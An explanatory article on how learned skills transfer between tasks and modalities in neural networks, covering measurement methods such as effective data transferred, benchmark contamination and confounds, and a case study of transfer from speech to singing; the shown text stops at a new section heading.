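# Transfer of learned skills across tasks and modalities in neural networks, and what it says about general intelligence

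## What skill transfer is and why it is tied to general intelligence

Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance on another. The term comes from psychology, where it describes human learning. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) gives the example of a driver who learns to handle a truck more quickly because they have already learned to drive a car. Machine learning researchers use the term in much the same sense for neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers. Training a network on English speech may improve its transcription of Mandarin, worsen it, or make no difference. How often each of these happens helps in judging whether such networks can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe a machine that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person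 can.

### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or the pixels of a photograph, into an output by running it through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that control this arithmetic are called weights. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights capture the patterns in the examples that help produce correct outputs.

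Developers train large language models, the networks that read and write text, in stages. In pre-training, the first stage, the network practises predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the web. Fine-tuning then trains the same network on narrower data, such as legal contracts or worked answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a problem without needing a worked answer to copy, a grader scores the result, and the training program uses the score to make the steps behind good attempts more likely. The problem and its grader together are called an environment. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but a model can still pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing them. Researchers call this in-context learning.

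Transfer is possible because the same weights serve many tasks. For example, training on English speech might shift some weights so that the network separates vowels from background noise more cleanly. This would also help it with Mandarin, which has vowels too. But if the shift tunes the network to distinctions that exist only in English, its performance on Mandarin may get worse.

### Kinds of transfer

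The source is the task or data a network trains on, and the target is the task on which researchers measure the effect. Positive transfer improves performance on the target, and negative transfer worsens it. Perkins and Salomon illustrate both with language learning. People find a language easier to learn if it is related to one they already speak, but they also make mistakes by carrying over word order and pronunciation from their mother tongue. The same pair of languages can therefore produce both positive and negative transfer, depending on which part of the learner's performance one measures.

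According to Perkins and Salomon, negative transfer in human learners mostly causes trouble early on and fades with experience. It has been a harder problem in machine learning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, attribute the harm to sources that are too loosely related to the target, and note that most researchers had described it only informally. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, still called it a long-standing and challenging problem, and reviewed about fifty methods for dealing with it.

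Near transfer occurs between tasks that share much of their structure, and far transfer between tasks that share little. A garage mechanic relies on near transfer to repair the engine of a new model built much like the old ones. A chess player who applies the maxim "take control of the center" to politics is attempting far transfer. Perkins and Salomon concede that near and far are intuitive notions with no metric behind them, and one of their examples is hard to classify because the two tasks have nearly the same structure but look very different. The first is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs. The second is a story psychologists wrote about three monsters passing crystal globes to one another, under rules logically equivalent to those for the rings. People who had solved one version usually failed to notice the connection and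 carried nothing over to the other, though they could do so once somebody pointed it out.

Transfer can also cross modalities, which are kinds of input or output such as text, images, sound or robot movements. A child who has read that a zebra looks like a horse with black and white stripes can use that description to recognize one at the zoo. Similarly, a network shows transfer across modalities if training on text improves its handling of images, or the reverse. Switching modalities can be a smaller change than switching tasks within one, since a photograph and its caption share most of their content, while a sonnet and a tax return are both text but have very little in common.

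Edge's *Transfer Learning*, an essay for general readers, describes two speech recognisers trained on the same Mandarin recordings, one starting fresh and the other having already learned English. The one that learned English first ends up better at Mandarin, and its English also improves. The essay gives no figures, and it notes that the tasks must be "related" in a way that nobody has yet defined precisely. It also describes transfer as likely to be one of the fundamental factors in creating general AI, if that ever happens.

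Research on people is a useful check on that expectation, because far transfer in humans is much less consistent than commonly believed. In the early 20th century, many educators believed that Latin disciplined the mind. The psychologist Edward Thorndike compared students who had and had not taken Latin, and found that the Latin students did no better in their other subjects. Perkins and Salomon report that several experiments on school programming courses were just as disappointing, although a few had positive results. Later, Sala and Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training in children. According to the British Psychological Society's *No "far transfer"*, the gains in broader abilities looked small to moderate overall, but better-designed studies found smaller gains, and the best found little or none. *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, a review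 that sorts the literature along nine dimensions, disputes that a single figure for far transfer makes sense, and judges the evidence substantial under some conditions.

Requiring strong far transfer before calling a machine general therefore sets a standard that people often fail to meet. People can, however, become competent at an unfamiliar task after modest practice. Comparisons between humans and machines are usually about this ability more than about far transfer, such as the benefits of studying Latin for other subjects.

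### Coverage and the reuse of skills

A network can be good at many tasks because what it learned for one helps it with others, or because its developers trained it on each one directly. The second kind of breadth is coverage, which requires no transfer. Each skill may be a narrow competence, meaning skill at a task that does not help with other tasks, but a network with enough of these will still look very broad from the outside.

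Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared two students in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem there is and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would do better in a later career, and Patel chose the one with 100 hours. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers train them on every existing competition problem and then on generated variations. Patel noted that the analogy doesn't explain what the 100-hour student had been doing beforehand. Sutskever answered only that such people have "it", which could mean raw talent or skills transferred from years of other learning.

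Two systems could both score 90% on the same hundred tasks even if developers trained one on all hundred and the other on only ten, with skills from those ten carrying over to the other ninety. They would differ on task 101, where the first system starts from nothing and needs a new set of examples, while the second may need few or none. The economy contains a great many tasks and new ones keep appearing, so the number of examples each additional task requires matters a good deal. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the objection that automating work would require millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It accepts that today's algorithms need a lot of data, but replies that developers would not have to rely on them because AI systems would first help to invent better ones.

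Real networks surely fall between these two imaginary systems. Training on a wide range of tasks may itself produce reuse, so a developer who does it has not necessarily settled for coverage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued this in a February 2026 interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei*. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, trained on a narrow slice of literary text, and on Amodei's account improvement there did not carry over well to other kinds of writing. He says generalisation appeared with its successor GPT-2, whose training text came from across the web. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as environments multiply from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks, and he says the purpose of building them is to get the model to generalise, not to cover each skill. He recalls giving a model from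 the GPT-2 period a list of house prices and floor areas. The model continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, although its training had never included that exact exercise. The anecdote is hard to weigh, because a large scrape of the web may well contain many similar tables.

### Why a list of abilities does not settle the matter

The same difficulty affects almost any claim that a model can do a particular task. A correct answer looks the same whether the model reused a general skill or had trained on something very similar, and the companies behind most leading models do not publish their training data. Developers have known for years about the simplest version of the problem, in which test items appear in the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes a search for such items. The search found 132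 items from a well-known test of pronoun understanding, though in a different format, and nearly all of several language-modelling benchmarks based on Wikipedia. For most other benchmarks, discarding the overlapping items changed the scores very little.

Such searches look for matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, which are harder to catch. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one such duplicate, and so did about 76% of the problems they checked from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The best standard filter removed no more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

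Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how this affects scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the other half, which was left out of the fine-tuning, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed at about 28%. They call this very near transfer shallow generalization. A reader who saw only the MuSR score would probably credit the model with better reasoning. They acknowledge that the comparison is weaker than it looks, because random guessing on the detective stories gives about 24%, so the model had little skill there to build on. In programming, the gain did carry over to another benchmark. Training on duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of programming exercises, from 55% to 67%.

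A model's score can also rise because the model has practised the kind of task on the test, even if no test item has leaked in original or reworded form. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of pre-training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 on the same practice material for each kind of task. The older models gained much more from it, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that most of the newer models' apparent advance came from earlier practice on these kinds of task.

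Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared the models on two further benchmarks. The newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, and then a lead of similar size appeared. Skill at answering multiple-choice questions had evidently carried over from one subject to another. This is positive transfer, but it is not what people usually mean by general intelligence. Telling such cases apart requires knowing what the models were trained on and running experiments that change the training and measure the result.

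### The dispute

People who accept all of this still disagree about what it implies for AGI. Some sceptics hold that generality consists in skills helping one another, and that current systems lack it because they need masses of examples for each skill and can get worse at unlike tasks when one network is trained on many of them. Sutskever, who is not a sceptic about AGI itself, told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. Patel put a related objection to Amodei, loosely attributing it to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning: a machine with the core of human learning would not need purpose-built environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. Amodei agreed that models need far more data than people and called this a genuine puzzle, but said it probably does not matter, since generalisation grows as training becomes larger and more varied. Others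 think that transfer may be unnecessary. If developers can bring every common task into the training data, a system could do most useful work even if its generalisation stayed shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a valid and fundamental objection to their own project, but they doubt that even perfect interpolation between training examples would amount in practice to handling tasks outside them.

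## How transfer is measured

A single network's score cannot establish transfer, because transfer means that training on the source caused the change in performance on the target. Researchers need to compare that network with a second one that did not train on the source but is otherwise the same. This is difficult because adding a source usually also adds data and computing time. Researchers have to choose which of these to equalise, and the choice can turn a positive result into a negative one.

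### Experimental designs

The most common method compares a fine-tuned network with a from-scratch baseline, a network of the same architecture trained only on the target. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used it to measure how much ordinary text helps a language model learn Python. They trained some models only on Python, and others on either text or an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages before moving to Python. They then tested how well each model predicted Python code held out of training.

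In a data ablation, researchers remove one source from the full mixture of training data, train a new network on the rest, and measure the drop in performance. For example, DataDecide, a public collection of language models, includes versions trained without code. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses such versions to study how fast errors on the HumanEval programming exercises fall as training data grows. The part of the error that more data can remove is usually modeled as proportional to 1/(data^β), so a larger β means faster improvement. The paper estimates β at 0.45 for the full mixture and 0.18 without code, which means that ten times as much data would shrink this part of the error by a factor of 2.8 with code in the mixture and only 1.5 without it. Because HumanEval is a test of code, this is at best evidence of near transfer.

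Researchers can measure transfer in more detail by varying how much data they add from a source. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on equal amounts of general instructions, mathematics and code. They then varied one of the three between a third and three times its original amount, holding the other two fixed. Extra instruction data also improved the model's predictions on mathematics and code, probably because those problems are phrased as instructions.

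In joint training, one network learns several tasks at once, and researchers compare it with networks that each learned one task. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) compared bilingual models with models trained on one language. Joint training is good at exposing negative transfer because all the tasks compete for the same weights until training ends. Fine-tuning can hide this damage, because a network may forget much of the source task while it learns the target task, and researchers don't have to test it on the source task again.

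The last design trains a network on many tasks and tests it on held-out ones. It comes closest to testing whether a system can handle something new, but the result depends on which tasks the researchers hold out and how many. *Gato's Generalisation*, a critical essay on DeepMind's multi-task agent Gato, objects that four held-out tasks are too few to support a claim of general ability. With so few, one task that happens to resemble the training data can decide the result.

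### Transfer gain and effective data

The simplest measure is a difference in score. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), a study of fine-tuning across tasks and languages, defines it this way:

transfer gain = 100 × (target score after training on the source − target score before)

For example, if fine-tuning a model on Spanish questions raised its accuracy on Swahili questions from 0.50 to 0.53, the gain would be 3 percentage points. The study also reports the share of targets with a gain above zero, so that one large improvement does not hide many small losses. Two more specialised scores are the Transferability Index, used for mathematics training, and TransferRate, used for networks that combine language and images.

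Differences in score are hard to compare. Going from 50% to 55% may be much easier than going from 94% to 99%, and a point on one test has no fixed relation to a point on another. A gain may also come from elicitation, where the training only brings out an ability the model already had.

Hernandez and colleagues avoid the problem of units by measuring the benefit of transfer as an amount of data. Their measure, effective data transferred, is the extra target data that a network trained from scratch would need to match the pre-trained one. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 hours of speech and then on 10 hours of singing, and transcribes sung lyrics as well as a network trained from scratch on 40 hours of singing. Transfer was then worth 30 hours of singing, and the total effective data is 40 hours, four times the singing data the developer collected.

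For Python, Hernandez and colleagues found that a power law described the results well:

effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (model size)^β

They measured data in characters and model size in parameters. For models first trained on text, the fit gave k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Making the model ten times larger therefore multiplies the effective data transferred by about 2.4. Ten times as much Python multiplies it by only 1.5, so the benefit of pre-training shrinks quickly relative to the amount of Python available. When data are scarce, the benefit can be very large. In one of their examples, a model with 40 million parameters had only 300,000 characters of Python, and its pre-training on text was worth roughly a thousand times that amount.

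The exponent α roughly measures the distance between source and target, with smaller values for closer pairs. It fell to 0.096 when half of the pre-training data was code in other languages, while β stayed at 0.38. Hernandez and colleagues therefore suspect that β depends on the network's design and the target but not the source. They estimated that a large model with almost no Python to learn from would gain about ten times as much effective data from the mix as from text alone, and were surprised that the other programming languages didn't help more. They concluded that developers should train on the target itself wherever they can.

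The law applies only when the target data amount to no more than a tenth of what the model would need to come within about 1% of its best possible performance. It also rests on a single target, one type of network and one training method, and Hernandez and colleagues didn't claim that other pairs would follow it. When Python was plentiful, their smallest models did better when trained from scratch. They call this ossification, based on the idea that pre-training can leave the weights hard to adapt to new data. In the singing example, a pre-trained network with 500 hours of singing would perform only as well as a from-scratch network with 450, for an effective transfer of −50 hours. They acknowledge that better tuning might have removed the effect, but Longpre and colleagues later found a similar crossover. A multilingual model fine-tuned on one language led at first, but a from-scratch model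 overtook it after between 144 and 283 billion tokens (fragments of text), depending on the language.

Other researchers have since adapted the measure. Li and colleagues used it to predict the best mixture of fine-tuning data. Their predicted mixtures gave a loss (a measure of prediction error) that was on average within 0.66% of the best they found by trying many mixtures. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, applied the measure across modalities, from text to forecasting series of numbers over time. They report a value of 6.8, meaning a randomly initialised network needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same error. This value measures a saving in training time, so it can't be compared directly with the Python figures, which count data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) predicts the loss directly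 from the amounts of pre-training and fine-tuning, without the conversion into data.

### What the comparison holds equal

The 30 hours in the singing example come from comparing the networks by their target data alone. The pre-trained network also had 1,000 hours of speech. If the baseline had been given another 1,000 hours of singing, for a total of 1,010, it would almost certainly have performed better. Pre-training on speech would then count as negative transfer, even though the pre-trained network had not changed. Equal target data is the right comparison for a developer who cannot get more singing, and equal total data is the right one for a developer who can buy singing as cheaply as speech.

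The score that Longpre and colleagues use for language pairs shows exactly where the two comparisons part. They train a model on one language with 42 billion tokens and note its loss. Then they count how many tokens a bilingual model, trained half on that language and half on another, needs to reach the same loss:

score = 2 − (bilingual model's tokens ÷ single-language model's tokens)

Suppose a monolingual model trains on 42 billion tokens. A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens to match it scores 0, because half of those tokens, 42 billion, are in the target language. A bilingual model that needs only 63 billion scores 0.5. It has seen 31.5 billion tokens of the target language, fewer than the monolingual model, so the second language helped. But it has trained on 50% more data in total, and a developer with a fixed budget would have done better to leave the second language out.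 Any score between 0 and 1 therefore means that adding the second language reduces the amount of target-language data needed but increases the total.

Computing time raises the same issue, and it was central to a dispute this year. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained language models to predict how grids of cells change step by step under a hidden rule, then trained them on text. They report up to 6% better language modelling and up to 1.6 times faster learning, which would be a striking case of far transfer. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, retested the idea with these grids and with sequences of matched brackets. Adding the artificial data to a fixed amount of text helped models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion. When the artificial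 data and the text shared a fixed computing budget, the artificial data never lowered the loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating the text worked better than using artificial data.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) are more positive about replacing text. They report that a small amount of training on short artificial exercises, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, let models reach the same loss with 55% of the original text. The disagreement remains open because Stern and colleagues did not test these exercises and used a different training set-up.

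Comparisons between models trained on one source and models trained on many often unintentionally leave the amount of data unmatched. For example, models trained on several languages can seem to transfer skills to new languages better than models trained on one. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) examined this for tasks about word meanings and attributed the advantage to larger training sets, not to the variety of languages.

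Comparisons also need to account for model size. If ten specialists are each as big as the joint network, together they have ten times as many weights. The joint network might perform worse than each specialist on that specialist's task and still be the best use of a fixed number of weights.

### Removing data and removing parts of a network

A data ablation changes the data a network is trained on, while a component ablation disables part of the trained network, such as a layer or a group of connections. The two are easy to confuse because both involve removing something and measuring how much worse the network performs.

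A data ablation can show whether training on speech caused an improvement in singing, but not where in the network the improvement lies. A component ablation can locate it and show whether speech and singing depend on the same parts. If disabling a layer ruins both, that still doesn't establish transfer, because the network might have learned everything in that layer from singing alone. In a data ablation, researchers must either replace the data they remove or train for less time, so they again have to decide what to hold equal.

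Jiang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained small networks on an artificial source task, kept only some of the layers, reset the others to random values and then trained on the target task. Attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and MLP layers, which process each position separately, contributed very differently. In one test, the networks learned to copy a sequence and then to look up a value in a long list. Keeping only the attention layers beat keeping the whole network by 80 percentage points, because the useful skill was in the attention layers and the other layers had learned something that interfered with it. Testing only the whole network would have greatly understated how much could transfer.

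A milder version of this method freezes part of the network. Roger and colleagues froze the middle layers of their language model and trained only its input and output layers on the numerical series. It reached the target error in fewer than half the steps needed by a network trained in full from random weights. The middle layers must therefore have been useful for forecasting without further training, although the language model's advantage was larger when all its layers were trained, which shows that adjusting the middle layers helped too.

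### Predicting transfer without running every experiment

Testing every pair of sources and targets takes a lot of compute, so researchers have started to estimate the results from fewer experiments. Longpre and colleagues published scores for 1,444 pairs drawn from 38 languages, but measured only 80 of them directly and inferred the rest from other training signals. Transfer tended to be greater between languages with a shared script or family. Across all pairs, however, transfer in one direction did not correlate significantly with transfer in the other. A single measure of similarity cannot capture this, because similarity is the same in both directions.

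Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, tried to predict an earlier table of this kind from published descriptions of each language's features. When they left out one language at a time, the correlation between predicted and measured transfer was about 0.7. It dropped to about 0.41 when both languages in a pair were new. Even the higher correlation was not clearly better than that of a prediction that ignored the features. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) found that the similarity of short word sequences in two bodies of text predicted how well a network's learning would carry over from one to the other. Both methods work best on cases close to those already measured, so they are least reliable for far transfer.

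Hamidieh and colleagues estimated transfer mostly from models that other people had trained. They collected 52 public models with known training mixtures and fitted the effect of eight kinds of data on eleven benchmarks. On HumanEval, a formula using only model size and the total amount of data explained 41% of the variation between models, and adding the mixture raised this to 92%. Mathematics data had a strong positive association with programming scores, while books and encyclopedias had a negative one. As the researchers note, these associations do not prove cause. They could arise because developers who add more mathematics also make other changes. The researchers then trained new models on the mixtures with the best and worst predicted scores, and the models ranked as predicted. This gives the method as a whole some causal support, but it does not confirm each estimate.

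### Confounds

Even a well-matched experiment can mislead if the source already contained the target. Spiesberger and colleagues' reworded test items were one example of such leakage. Hernandez and colleagues worried that their text might contain scraps of Python, because their larger models could predict some Python before any fine-tuning, about as well as if 0.3% of the text had been Python. To test this, they added that much Python to the text. If leaked code had explained the original result, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python. It rose 4.5 times instead, which suggests that the original text contained much less than 0.3% Python and that most of the effect was real transfer.

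Limited capacity works in the opposite direction and can hide transfer that is really there. A network has only so many weights, and each extra task takes up some of them. Longpre and colleagues separated the two effects by fitting the loss on each language to a formula in which K is the number of languages:

loss = minimum loss + A × K^0.11 / (model size)^α + B × K^−0.04 / (data per language)^β

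The exponents α and β here are unrelated to those in the Python law. The model-size term grows as languages are added, which reflects crowding. The data term shrinks because the languages help one another, so each needs less data of its own. To support four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer would need a model about 1.4 times larger and 2.74 times as much data in total, or 32% less per language. At a fixed model size, the same languages could appear only to interfere with one another. Researchers should therefore repeat a negative result with a larger network before concluding that the tasks conflict.

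General warm-up of the weights is harder to rule out. A new network's random weights may be poorly scaled for learning, and almost any training might bring them into a better range. The network would then learn the target faster without having acquired any skill from the source. *Gato's Generalisation* calls this possibility "burn-in" but offers no experiment that would settle it. Jiang and colleagues have since tried several. The benefit disappeared when they put the symbols in the artificial sequences in random order. It also mostly disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. Simple warm-up therefore cannot explain those gains.

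Stern and colleagues found a case where poor initial values in the baseline may explain much of the apparent benefit of transfer. They first reproduced one of the cellular automata experiments and got a 5.4% improvement from the artificial data. When they then changed the scale of the random initial values in one part of the network, the baseline improved by 9.0% and the advantage of the artificial data vanished. They did not readjust the amount of artificial data for the new initial values, so Lee and colleagues could fairly reply that the method might still do better. But a shuffling test would not have revealed the problem, because the patterns might supply real structure and still give the network nothing that it couldn't get from better initial values.

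Improvement on particular tasks is stronger evidence that a skill has transferred than broad improvement, because a general warm-up should help with most tasks. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports such a specific improvement in small language models. An early exercise in tracking a stack of items, which took up as little as 1% of training, raised scores by up to 3.9 points on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. General text prediction stayed about the same, and scores on questions that only required comparing separate facts did not consistently improve. This result also complicates the conclusion of Stern and colleagues, who mainly measured general text prediction and might have missed a gain this specific.

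Sometimes perception transfers rather than the skill of interest. A network that has learned to caption photographs may learn a video game faster because it can already pick out objects on the screen, even if it has learned nothing about planning. This is positive transfer, but not transfer of game-playing. *Gato's Generalisation* suggests that something similar may explain part of Gato's results, and proposes further ablations that remove the image data separately from the control tasks. If removing the images also removes the benefit, perception is the likelier explanation.

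Finally, researchers may tune their new method more carefully than the baseline. Training involves many settings, such as how far the weights move at each step, and a poor choice can lower performance by more than transfer raises it. Earlier work on artificial data had often trained the comparison network in two phases, resetting part of the training process in between. Stern and colleagues found that this reset made the comparison network worse, which would have made the artificial data look more useful than it was. Uneven tuning can also put joint training at a disadvantage. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, points out that networks learn and overfit different modalities at different rates, so a single training schedule for all of them is likely to be a poor compromise. A joint network may then perform worse than well-tuned specialists even if its tasks would have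 helped one another under a better schedule.

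## Speech and singing

Speaking and singing use the same parts of the body. The vocal folds make a buzzing sound, and the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose) shapes it into phonemes, the sounds such as "b" and "ee" that make up words. The vocal tract also strongly influences a voice's timbre, the quality that lets listeners tell two people apart even when both sing the same note. A network that has learned to pick out phonemes and voices in speech should therefore learn to process songs more easily than an untrained network would.

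Speech and singing differ most in pitch and timing. A speaker's pitch slides within each syllable and changes with the meaning of the sentence, often rising at the end of a question. A singer has to hit the notes of a melody and hold them for a set time, which stretches the vowels. The singer may also spread one syllable over several notes. Recorded songs usually have accompaniment as well, which is probably harder to separate from the voice than traffic noise because the instruments keep to the same beat and key as the singer.

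This suggests that knowledge of phonemes and timbre should carry over from speech to singing, and that the skill of isolating a voice should carry over in part. Training on speech should help little with control of melody, which might get worse if one network has to learn both speech and singing.

Transfer from speech to singing would be valuable because singing data are scarce. *A Systematic Exploration of Joint-training for Singing Voice Synthesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to copyright restrictions and the high cost of annotation. The two public collections it uses contain about one hour and five hours of singing. *VocalRender* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists some larger collections with professional annotations, but none exceeds 100 hours, whereas speech collections have reached 100,000 hours.

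### Transcribing lyrics

An early test supported the prediction about phonemes. *Transfer Learning of wav2vec 2.0 for Automatic Lyric Transcription* (Ou, Gu and Wang, 2022) adapted wav2vec 2.0, a speech network from Facebook, to singing. In pre-training, the network had learned to pick the content of hidden stretches of unlabelled speech from a set of candidates. Fine-tuning on 960 hours of transcribed speech then taught it to write down words. Ou and colleagues added a new output stage and trained the whole network on 149 hours of karaoke singing.

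After both stages of speech training, the network's word error rate on singing was 13.0%. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words actually sung. The error rate was 14.6% without the training on transcribed speech, and 39.1% when the network started from random weights. Most of the benefit therefore came from unlabelled speech, which has no transcripts.

The 26-point gap probably exaggerates that benefit. Ou and colleagues appear to have trained the randomly initialized network with the settings they chose for the pre-trained one, including a very low learning rate meant to preserve what the pre-trained network had learned from speech. A randomly initialized network has no such learning to preserve and usually needs a higher rate. The best earlier system learned from the same singing data without a large speech dataset, and its error rate was only 15.0%.

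That system is a stronger baseline. The speech-trained network matched it with 10 hours of singing (14.8%), so by the effective-data measure of Hernandez and colleagues, training on speech replaced about 139 hours of singing. Compared with the random network, it replaced more than 149 hours, since even ten minutes of singing brought the speech-trained network's error rate down to 37.0%. But the earlier system has a different architecture, and some of the 139 hours may reflect a better design. The transfer is clearly positive, but its size depends heavily on the baseline.

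Accompaniment remained a problem. Wav2vec 2.0 had learned from recordings of single voices, so Ou and colleagues first used a separate program to extract the vocals from songs with instruments. Error rates on three collections of such songs were still between 28% and 33%.

### Separating a voice from the music

Speech enhancement, which removes noise and echo from recordings of people talking, is the closest speech task to extracting vocals from songs. *Teaching Speech Enhancement Models to Sing* (Bereuter, Plumbley and Sontacchi, 2026) trained two existing speech enhancement networks to extract singing. One is a band-split network, which divides the sound into frequency bands and estimates how much of each belongs to the voice. It had already trained on about 700 hours of audio. The other is a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps to produce a clean voice. It had already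 trained on about 87 hours. Only about 35 hours of singing data were available.

The table gives the average signal-to-distortion ratio on test songs, in decibels (dB). Higher is better, and each additional 10 dB means a tenth as much distortion for the same amount of voice.

| Training | Band-split network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the unprocessed song) | −4.28 | −4.28 |
| Speech only | 3.48 | 1.12 |
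| Singing only | 8.05 | 6.94 |
| Speech, then low-rank fine-tuning on singing | 8.76 to 9.23 | 7.23 |
| Speech, then full fine-tuning on singing | 9.87 | 7.62 |

The speech networks removed a good deal of the accompaniment before they had trained on any songs. The band-split network improved the recordings by 7.8 dB, compared with 12.3 dB for the same design trained on singing. Some of this may be leakage, because Bereuter and colleagues mention that large speech-enhancement datasets include some singing.

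Training on speech followed by full fine-tuning beat training on singing alone by 1.8 dB in the band-split network and 0.7 dB in the diffusion model. These figures need some caution because Bereuter and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best on the test songs themselves. The advantage shrank to 0.9 and 0.4 dB on a second collection, which played no part in this choice and where the task was to recover the voice as it sounded before studio effects. Scores also varied a lot from clip to clip, with standard deviations of roughly 4 to 7 dB, so the smaller gains could use confirmation.

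Full fine-tuning damaged the original skill. On PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality, the band-split network fell from 2.80 to 2.52 and the diffusion model from 2.49 to 2.09. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing each original weight matrix W and adding a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

output = W × input + (α/r) × B × A × input

The rank r sets how thin the two matrices are, and α scales the correction, so setting α to zero restores the speech network exactly. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million weights, while a rank-16 correction has only 32,000. In the band-split network, rank 16 added 6% to the total number of weights and achieved 0.7 dB of the 1.8 dB gain. Rank 128 added 48% and achieved 1.2 dB.

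LoRA preserves speech enhancement because a developer can switch its correction to the weights off for speech and on for songs. The model relies mostly on the frozen speech weights in both settings, so it does reuse what it learned from speech, but neither setting has to perform well on both tasks.

More singing data may help more than any of this. Bereuter and colleagues also tested a network that another developer had trained from scratch for singing, with more than three times as many weights and additional, undisclosed training data. It scored 11.78 dB.

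### Generating speech and singing with one network

Melody causes more trouble when a network has to produce a voice. *UniVoice* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that uses the same 0.3 billion weights to turn text into speech, or lyrics and notes into singing. It was trained on 30,000 hours of speech and 35,000 hours of singing. The paper argues that the two kinds of training examples would conflict if a single encoder handled all the inputs. Speech examples have no notes to follow, so they would push the weights that handle melody towards a constant output, while singing examples would push the same weights towards tracking every note.

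Factorised conditioning gives phonemes, melody and timbre separate input channels into one shared network. The melody channel carries the notes for singing and a learned placeholder for speech, so speech examples never change the weights of the melody encoder. The network also receives a label specifying speech or singing.

Without factorised conditioning, the phoneme error rate rose from 5.26% to 12.31% in speech and from 16.22% to 23.45% in singing. This is good evidence that speech and singing interfere with each other when developers simply mix them. But every version in this component ablation trained on the same data, so the results can't show whether speech helped singing. Zheng and colleagues did not train a version on only the 35,000 hours of singing, which might have done better or worse than 16.22%.

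They claim positive transfer and support the claim with a mathematical bound. According to the bound, joint training can improve speech by no more than the useful information that singing contributes through the shared weights. This is an upper limit, so it is equally compatible with no improvement or with harm. They also claim that sharing cannot hurt once factorisation has removed the conflict over melody. That ignores the network's limited capacity, which Longpre and colleagues found to worsen performance when one model learns many languages.

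Comparisons with other systems give only weak evidence. UniVoice had nearly the same phoneme error rate in speech as F5-TTS (5.21%), a speech-only system of the same size that trained on 100,000 hours of speech. Training on singing may have made up for UniVoice having 70,000 fewer hours of speech, or 30,000 hours may already have been enough for clear pronunciation. UniVoice was worse at copying a speaker's voice, with a similarity score of 67.4 compared with 72.7 for F5-TTS. Zheng and colleagues also compare UniVoice with Vevo1.5, an earlier system for both speech and singing, but they report Vevo1.5's singing error rate as 24.72% in their abstract and 45.07% in their results, so the margin is hard to interpret.

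### Adding and removing speech

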